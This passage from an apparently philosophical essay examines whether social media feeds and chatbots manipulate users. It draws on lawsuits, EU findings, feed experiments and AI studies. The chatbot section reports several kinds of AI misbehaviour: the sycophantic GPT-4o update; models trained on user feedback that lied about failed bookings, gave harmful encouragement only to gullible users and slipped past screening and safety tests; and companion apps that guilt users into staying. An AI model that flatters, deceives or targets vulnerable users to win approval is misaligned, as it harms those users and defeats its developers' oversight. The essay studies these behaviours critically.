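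The documents are more useful, although those that the press quoted mostly concern growth. The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) quotes one about winning over teenagers: "we must bring them in as tweens". According to a second document, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to come back to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. Both suggest that Meta wanted young users to come back and measured whether they did, which supports the "directed" half of the second premise. Neither explains how Meta chose among ways of bringing them back.

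A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The jurors found that the company had knowingly damaged the mental health of children and had hidden its knowledge that adults were sexually exploiting children through its services. *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that a separate $25 billion penalty in New Mexico, in October 2026, followed a jury's finding that Meta had misled Facebook users about data privacy and its handling of hate speech, rather than a finding about feeds.

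Most other cases that have come close to a verdict have ended in settlements. American states accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children and hiding the danger from the public, and a federal trial began in Oakland in August 2026. Within days, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle 47 states' claims, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). Later reports put the total at up to $18 billion and said nearly every state and territory was taking part. Florida rejected the deal, and Meta will withhold $5.3 billion unless TikTok and YouTube reach similar agreements, according to *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* (Morris).

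The second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection. Meta settled with both plaintiffs in October and Snap in early November, as Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported. Morris, citing Bloomberg, puts the number of cases still pending at about 9,800.

A company may settle because it expects to lose or because the publicity from a trial would hurt it more than settling, so a settlement does not establish that the allegations are true. It also keeps further evidence from coming out in court. Zuckerberg would probably have testified at the Oakland trial, where the states' lawyers could have asked him what Meta had been willing to give up for the sake of young users.

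The terms are some evidence of what the states thought was wrong. Meta agreed to a hard cap on children's daily use, pauses during use, limits on features such as "like" counts, and an end to push notifications during school hours. These measures limit how long and how often the feed can influence a child. They don't require Meta to change how the feed selects posts while the child is using it, so a feed that was careless in Klenk's sense before the settlement could still be careless under it.

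### The European Commission's preliminary findings

In Europe the main proceedings are under the Digital Services Act, and the Commission has looked more closely at how the feeds work. All its findings on addictive design are preliminary. The companies can inspect the file and reply before the Commission decides whether they have broken the law. If it finally decides against a company, it could fine that company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

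The first finding, in February 2026, concerned TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded important signs of compulsive use when it assessed its own risks, including how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. The Commission drew on TikTok's internal data and documents, published research and interviews with experts. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

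In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs* reports that the Commission suggested turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and making recommendations less focused on engagement. Eunews (2026) reports that in early September a spokesperson said neither Meta nor TikTok had offered commitments good enough to close the cases.

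If the Commission is right that the companies had figures on night-time use and disregarded them, they were indifferent to a sign that people were using the apps against their own judgement. This is some evidence of carelessness, but it isn't conclusive, because a company can care about overuse without caring whether it shows users reasons to stop. TikTok, for example, could have responded to the same figures by locking every child out at ten o'clock, which would have protected their sleep without showing them any such reason.

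On 6 November 2026, the European Commission made a further preliminary finding against TikTok, about the ranking itself. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which a person who interacts with videos about, say, sadness or body image sees more and more of them. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports that TikTok has a "not interested" button, but that in the Commission's view its algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch than to their express choice to see less of something.

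Suppose Ruth presses the button to indicate that videos about dieting aren't worth her time, then watches the next one to the end because she can't look away. If the feed shows her a third, it is selecting videos based on evidence of what holds her attention rather than her own judgement of what she has reason to watch. Of everything in the European cases, this comes closest to Klenk's second condition. The Commission has suggested that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences and stop using viewing time as a signal, which would change which videos the feed favours, not just how long people are exposed to it.

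TikTok disputes the account. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that the company told Reuters the Commission had distorted the platform's architecture and that users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. A leaked internal document is consistent with the Commission's description, though it is now old. *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (Smith, 2021) published a simplified formula from the document, whose authenticity TikTok confirmed. The formula added up weighted predictions of likes, comments, plays and playing time, and according to the document, the company sought to increase retention and time spent.

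### What ranked feeds do to people

Studies of users can show whether this kind of ranking changes how long people stay, what they see and what they think. The most notorious, now mainly of historical interest, is *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). It reported that Facebook had hidden some emotional posts from the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week in 2012. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small. The experiment caused an outcry because nobody had asked the users for specific consent, but it hardly shows that a feed can control people's moods.

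Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what people said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected tweets from the feeds of 806 American users. Each person rated about ten tweets that the algorithm had ranked highest and about ten that would have come first if the feed had shown the newest tweets first. Among the political tweets, 62 per cent of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of the most recent ones. The figures for hostility to the other political side were 46 per cent and 38 per cent.

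Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets, but not the political ones it chose. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by people's own ratings, the result was less anger and hostility, though possibly also more tweets that the reader already agreed with. The audit covers ten tweets at a time from one platform, and people's ratings may reflect what they think they ought to want. Even so, it counts against the defence that engagement is a good stand-in for what people value, at least for political tweets in early 2023.

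Removing algorithmic ranking did not significantly affect users' political polarisation or knowledge in a large experiment conducted with Meta. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election, with more than 20,000 participants on each of Facebook and Instagram. Participants did spend less time on Facebook without the ranking. Those who kept it spent 73 per cent more time there than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more.

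A newer experiment on X suggests why turning off a ranking algorithm may reveal little about its effect on opinion. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more and shifted toward conservative positions on some questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. People who moved the other way did not shift back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept seeing those activists' posts after it was turned off. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

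For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that re-sorted the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 presidential campaign, without X's cooperation. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party, and the extension moved them up or down. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt about two degrees colder. The change is small for one person but may matter across a country if it lasts, and the study was too short to show whether it does.

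These political effects don't show that X's feed manipulates anyone's politics under Klenk's definition. If the feed promoted activists only because people replied to them, the shift in opinion was a by-product of seeking replies. The increase in engagement matters more to the argument, because engagement is what the formulas reward. The experiments by Guess and Gauthier and their colleagues show that ranking leads some people to use a platform more than they otherwise would. If the ranking is also careless, some of them may have been manipulated into that extra use.

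Another explanation is that ranked feeds hold people longer by helping them find better things to read. The slight overall preference that Milli and colleagues found suggests that this is partly true, but a study of self-control suggests that it is not the whole explanation. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) paid some of about 2,000 American smartphone users to cut down and let some set limits for themselves. From the users' responses, they estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. The figure depends on their model of habit and temptation, and it covers whole apps, so the share due to ranking is unknown.

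### Satisfaction surveys and user controls

Platforms can reply that they no longer rank by engagement alone. YouTube has made the most detailed case. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, one of its engineering executives, explained that the company asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Since few people answer the surveys, YouTube trains a model to predict everyone else's ratings and uses the predictions in its recommendations.

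A feed may well be better for its users if it aims for high ratings instead of minutes watched. Suppose Ruth's company makes this change and tries to collect as many high ratings as it can. The lighthouse documentary now ranks above the garden disasters, but the company still has to choose how to present it. It can display a line saying what the film covers and why it might interest her, or it can start the film automatically with a shot of a storm. Out of 1,000 people like Ruth, 300 watch after reading the line, and 240 of them rate the film highly. With autoplay, 500 watch and 350 rate it highly, so the system chooses autoplay.

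The new feed serves its users' interests better than one that shows the line, because more people end up with an evening they are glad of. Its influence is still careless, because the company didn't choose autoplay in order to reveal reasons to users. Like the school board that moves the salad to eye level, the company cares whether people have reasons for what they do, but not whether its method shows them those reasons. Under Klenk's definition, this is manipulation, and anyone who finds the verdict absurd in Ruth's case has another reason to think the definition is too broad.

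A satisfaction-ranked feed need not be careless, however. Klenk counts an appeal to authority as persuasion, and a recommendation can work in the same way. If the company tells Ruth that it puts a video first when it expects her to find it worth her time, the video's position gives her a reason to watch, much as a trusted friend's advice would. The feed is not careless if the company ranks by satisfaction partly to give her such advice. This defence doesn't apply to a feed that ranks by predicted minutes, because the fact that she will probably keep watching is no reason for her to start.

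It therefore matters why companies use surveys, and they have an obvious commercial motive. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey, Sigerson and colleagues (2024) collected public evidence and the views of people who had worked on such systems. They concluded that ranking by predicted engagement makes users more likely to keep coming back, and that adding survey answers can increase this retention further. So a company that cared only about retention would have good reason to ask people what they valued. Distinguishing it from a company that cares about the answers would require knowing whether it keeps the surveys when they reduce retention, and YouTube has not published the test results that would show this.

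Some user controls, like Ruth's autoplay switch, don't change the ranking itself. All user controls raise the same doubt about motive, and a further doubt about whether they work. For a Mozilla Foundation study, *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) analysed data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension. On YouTube, pressing "Not interested" prevented only about 11 per cent of unwanted recommendations, "Dislike" about 12 per cent, and "Don't recommend channel" 43 per cent. These percentages are rough, because the researchers judged whether a video was unwanted by its similarity to the one the person had rejected. Still, buttons that prevent as little as the first two are poor evidence that a company defers to its users' judgement.

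Internal documents in Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok describe a control that worked even less well. *TikTok executives know about app's effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reported that a tool for limiting screen time had reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." According to the complaint, the company measured the tool's success partly by whether media coverage of it improved public trust. Kentucky selected these quotations, and TikTok objected that the complaint took them out of context. If they are representative, the company's reason for offering the tool had little to do with helping teenagers act on their own judgement.

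### The state of each premise

The first premise depends on how one defines manipulation, so no finding about a deployed feed can establish it. The Los Angeles jury applied negligence law, and the Commission is applying a statute about systemic risk.

The evidence for the second premise is much better than it was in 2020, when Klenk had to infer what feeds aim at largely from business models. It is now hard to deny that some feeds direct their influence at engagement, unless one insists that only minds can aim at things. X has published formulas that reward engagement, and leaked internal documents from Facebook and TikTok describe the same kind of objective.

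Feeds that rank mainly by predicted responses are probably careless, because nothing in the published formulas or known launch decisions suggests that showing people their reasons played a part. The case is strongest for X's feed as its engineers described it in 2023. It is weaker for YouTube, which at least surveys users about whether a video was worth watching. The inference rests on an incomplete record for every platform, since companies have not published all the rules that govern what a feed may show or how. No court or regulator has examined the point, and none of the experiments tested whether a feed favors showing people reasons when engagement is equal.

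The second premise is therefore probably true of *some* software agents. The number of people such feeds have manipulated is far less certain. The experiments show that ranking increases use, but they can't separate the hours people spent because a feed disregarded their reasons from the hours they spent because it found them something good.

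## Evidence on chatbots and AI companions

A feed can only choose among things other people have made, but a chatbot writes its own messages. If Ruth asks a chatbot how to prune her pear tree, it can tell her to wait until winter and explain why, which clearly shows her a reason. It can also tell her she has a natural gift for gardening. Which answer she gets depends on what the developer rewarded in training and on the instructions of the company that runs the service.

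It is also harder to say which behaviour a chatbot's influence targets. The target might be a thumbs-up, another message, a renewed subscription or a donation to charity. A chatbot could be careless about people's reasons for one of these while giving them excellent reasons for another.

### How approval can reward agreement

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. Engineers first train a model that can already produce text on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. When choosing the signals, the company considers whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (its written rules for its models) and whether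 users like them. The weight of each signal helps determine how the finished model behaves.

People sometimes like an answer because it agrees with them. Suppose Omar asks a chatbot whether his Portuguese is good enough to negotiate a lease in Lisbon. A candid answer tells him that it isn't yet and lists the phrases he gets wrong, while a flattering answer tells him that he is ready. In this invented case, the signals for correctness and helpfulness give the candid answer 0.9 and the flattering one 0.6. But 80 per cent of users like Omar give the flattering answer a thumbs-up, and only 50 per cent give one to the candid answer. If approval has a weight of *w*, the totals are:

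Candid answer: 0.9 + 0.5*w*

Flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.8*w*

Training favours the candid answer when *w* is below 1 and the flattering answer when *w* is above 1, even though nobody has told the model to flatter anyone. Researchers call the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much "sycophancy".

As with the bonus in Omar's language app, whether the charge of manipulation holds depends on the size of the weight *w*. If *w* is large, the chatbot flatters Omar because flattery wins approval. If *w* is small, he gets a list of his mistakes because the chatbot is also rewarded for correctness and helpfulness. The simple version of the crowding-out argument therefore doesn't apply to a chatbot with several reward signals.

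### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI has said that it got the balance wrong in an update to GPT-4o, a model that people used through ChatGPT. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more eager to please. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

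OpenAI's tests before launch did not catch this, and none of them specifically measured sycophancy. Scores on its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the scores and user reactions and launched it. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that this had been a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

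Outsiders rarely see a launch record like this one, and it gives mixed evidence on whether OpenAI cared only about users' approval. Trial users liked the new version and testers were uneasy about it, and OpenAI sided with the users and launched it. Yet the company withdrew it within days, which is not what one would expect if it cared only about approval. Public complaint may have forced the withdrawal, though. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up and said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so its reputation was at stake.

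In that statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Like YouTube's satisfaction surveys, this might serve users better without settling Klenk's question. OpenAI later made a more relevant promise, to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if user trials looked good. If it keeps that promise, users' approval will no longer decide whether a model with such problems is launched.

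OpenAI's account does not list time spent among the training rewards. But OpenAI's trials compare versions on usage patterns as well as ratings, so they could select for engagement in the same way as the outer training process in Krueger and colleagues' simulations.

### Different answers for susceptible users

In GPT-4o's training, users' ratings were one signal among several. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when they are the only signal. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated their conversations with it. The researchers then retrained the model to produce more of what the users liked and less of what they disliked, and repeated the process.

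Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for the user, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In conversations modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

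Most people would not reward a therapist for harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Only gullible or overdependent users rewarded harmful encouragement, while independent users rewarded good advice. Even when gullible users made up 2 per cent of the population, the model learned to recognise them from details in their background. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

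If a concern for reasons has to persist when incentives change, this model is careless with all its users, not just the gullible 2 per cent. It gave independent users good advice largely because they rewarded it, and its conversations with gullible users show what it does when good advice is no longer rewarded. An investigator who posed only as an independent user would therefore find nothing wrong. Klenk's political trickster behaves similarly, switching to sound arguments on discovering that the voters are well informed. The comparison is imperfect, because the model's original safety training may explain some of the good advice.

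The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers had made some of them very easy to please. In another setting, users who tried something harmful on the chatbot's advice enjoyed it and then gave the chatbot higher ratings, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic. But they argue that the same thing would happen if even a small minority of real users rewarded bad advice. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained on human ratings learned to mislead human raters about factual and coding questions. Such training rewards seeming right, which is close to the indifference to truth that Frankfurt called bullshit.

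### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is and then tested its effects on people. They put requests for advice to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or proposed 49 per cent more often than people did. Two thousand of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases.

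Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse the person's conduct and another to disapprove of it. Afterwards, people who had talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends. They also thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

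In another of the experiments, the researchers told some participants that a person had written a response and told others that an AI had written it. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its endorsement swayed them just as much. This is a problem for the view that manipulation has to be hidden, if that view requires the source to be hidden.

Endorsing responses were also less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or address that person's point of view. This may matter more to Klenk's argument than the change in attitude. Someone who has fallen out with a friend usually has some reason to apologise, and a chatbot that leaves out the friend's side doesn't present that reason. Like the recruiter who doesn't mention the drop-out rate, it falls short of Klenk's later ideal of revealing the reasons on both sides, even if everything it says in the user's favour is true.

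It is harder to decide whether the lost apology is part of the manipulation. If training rewards approval, a chatbot makes people feel that they are in the right because that feeling leads them to rate it highly, so the feeling is part of the method. The lost apology does not improve the rating, so by Klenk's definition it is an accidental side effect, although the friend may mind it most.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral responses as agreement. Some of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot making people more contrite. The researchers also told their chatbot what attitude to take, so the experiments show what sycophancy does but not why commercial models are sycophantic. Several of the 11 models are now old, and current ones may have different rates.

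### Companions that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support, and their makers usually earn more if people keep talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what these apps do when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to a program. Users did so in 23 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of conversations in two other collections.

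The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and say it was leaving. They did this 200 times per app, and two people independently judged whether each reply used emotional manipulation to prolong the chat.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Showed advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
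| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average was 37.4 per cent excluding Flourish, a wellness app. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others claimed that the companion would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described the companion physically holding the user back.

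Advertising alone doesn't explain these figures, since the apps that showed advertisements had two of the highest rates and one of the lowest. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of advertising from that of the apps' other differences. An app can gain from users who find it hard to leave whether it sells advertisements, which bring in more money the longer people stay, or subscriptions, which depend mainly on renewals. If an advertiser paid for the companion to recommend a product, the target behaviour would become a purchase, and the sales pitch would come from something the user treats as a friend.

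De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. People who got a plain farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those who read "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics, which included pleading and pretending to grab the user's arm, kept people for between 42 and 63 seconds. In a further experiment, hinting at something more to say worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

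The hint worked by making people curious. Anger helped to explain why people wrote more after the manipulative replies, often to complain or correct the companion. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of people who wrote back, three quarters repeated that they were leaving. This is some of the best evidence of how any software agent affects its users, because it compares what people did with what they said they were trying to do. However, the study had told them when to say goodbye, so some may not have particularly wanted to leave, and a minute and a half is a small loss of time.

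The hint reveals a reason to stay only if the companion has something worth hearing. In the experiment, the researchers took the hint from a real app and used the same line whatever the conversation had been about. The pleading reply, "I exist solely for you", also reveals a reason to stay only if the companion really suffers when people log off.

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether commercial companions give such replies because of training, developers' instructions or some unplanned effect. Some replies may also come from the fiction a character was written for. The researchers picked popular characters at random on three of the apps, and on Character.ai users create characters themselves, so a companion might grab the user's arm because somebody wrote it as a jealous lover. If the app then promotes that character because people spend longer with it, the promotion is careless,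 even if the character's author only wanted a good story.

In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and said how they would react. Pleading and physical restraint made them much more inclined to stop using the app. The hint did not, although they found it more manipulative than a plain goodbye. A company that tested all these replies and kept the ones with the best long-term retention would therefore probably drop the pleading and keep the hint. Flourish, a companion app, uses neither, but one app isn't enough to tell whether its focus on wellness is the reason.

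### Persuasion by the number of claims

The hint works by withholding information, but the most persuasive chatbots in recent experiments provide a lot of it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a model or a person.

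The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the models shifted views by a further 4.6 points. Many of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap but did not close it.

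The models seem to have won simply by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits cut the checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

None of this makes the models manipulative. A true claim that counts in favour of a policy is a reason to support it, and someone who has heard a few dozen such claims may have better grounds for her opinion than she had before. The same is true of an experiment in which people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, people gave an average of 6.6 pence more after talking to professional fundraisers and 21.3 pence more after talking to an AI. The researchers had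 instructed the AI to explain what a donation achieves, which is a reason to donate.

But they chose that approach because earlier research had found it effective, and a campaign would presumably choose it for that reason too. Success doesn't show whether anyone cares about reasons, just as it didn't with Omar's app once the message about Lisbon got the most responses.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and the total number of claims a persuader made predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had made things up.

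A false claim doesn't show people a reason they actually have. If false claims persuade as well as true ones, a system rewarded only for changing minds has no incentive to check its facts, and so has the incentives of a bullshitter. The experiment doesn't show that the models were indifferent to truth. Their accuracy varied widely, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, so something other than the goal of persuading may have shaped their output.

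The effects also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers who each had a single conversation. People who talk to a chatbot every day might change more, or might learn to discount what it says.

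### Written rules and the tests behind them

A developer can forbid some of these methods in writing, but a written rule changes a chatbot's answers only if training or supervision gives it enough weight. OpenAI's Model Spec, whose principles include honesty and transparency, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update in April 2025. The rule had too little weight to stop the model from flattering people.

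A rule against flattery also does not require a chatbot to show reasons. A chatbot could obey it by curtly telling Omar that he isn't ready for Lisbon. OpenAI came closer to Klenk's standard when it wrote that it wants ChatGPT to help people explore ideas and make decisions, since it is hard to help someone decide without showing them relevant considerations. If training rewarded this goal heavily enough that the chatbot kept giving reasons even when flattery would have been more popular, revealing reasons would play a decisive role in its answers. OpenAI's statements about the update do not include the reward weights that would settle whether this was the case.

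Enforcing principles during training is hard. Williams and colleagues used a second model to screen out harmful simulated conversations before the chatbot learned from them. In one version, the second model used a written list of principles. Screening reduced harm in some settings, but no version clearly worked best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about tickets, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three quarters of it.

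Standard tests might miss the problem as well. The models that had learned to exploit users often scored no worse than the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the scores did not change. Adding safety examples improved the therapy model's scores without making it much safer. Asking the models to reason before answering did not solve the problem either, because they nearly always justified their harmful advice as good for the user.

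After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. Such tests can show whether a model agrees with people too readily, and Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments show how much a model can change people's views. Neither measures carelessness. As with Ruth's feed, the right test for manipulation depends on how one defines the word.

Klenk gives the example of a health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and tells him, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". A tester who defines manipulation as hidden influence might ask whether the user knows that the assistant can see his purchases. One who defines it as pressure would object to the shaming. A tester using Klenk's definition would have to find out why the assistant chose shame. She could tell it that the meal was for the man's daughter, or that his doctor wants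 him to gain weight, and see whether it still reproaches him. She should also repeat the test with users who seem gullible or lonely, since a chatbot trained on users' approval may take reasons into account only with people who insist on them.
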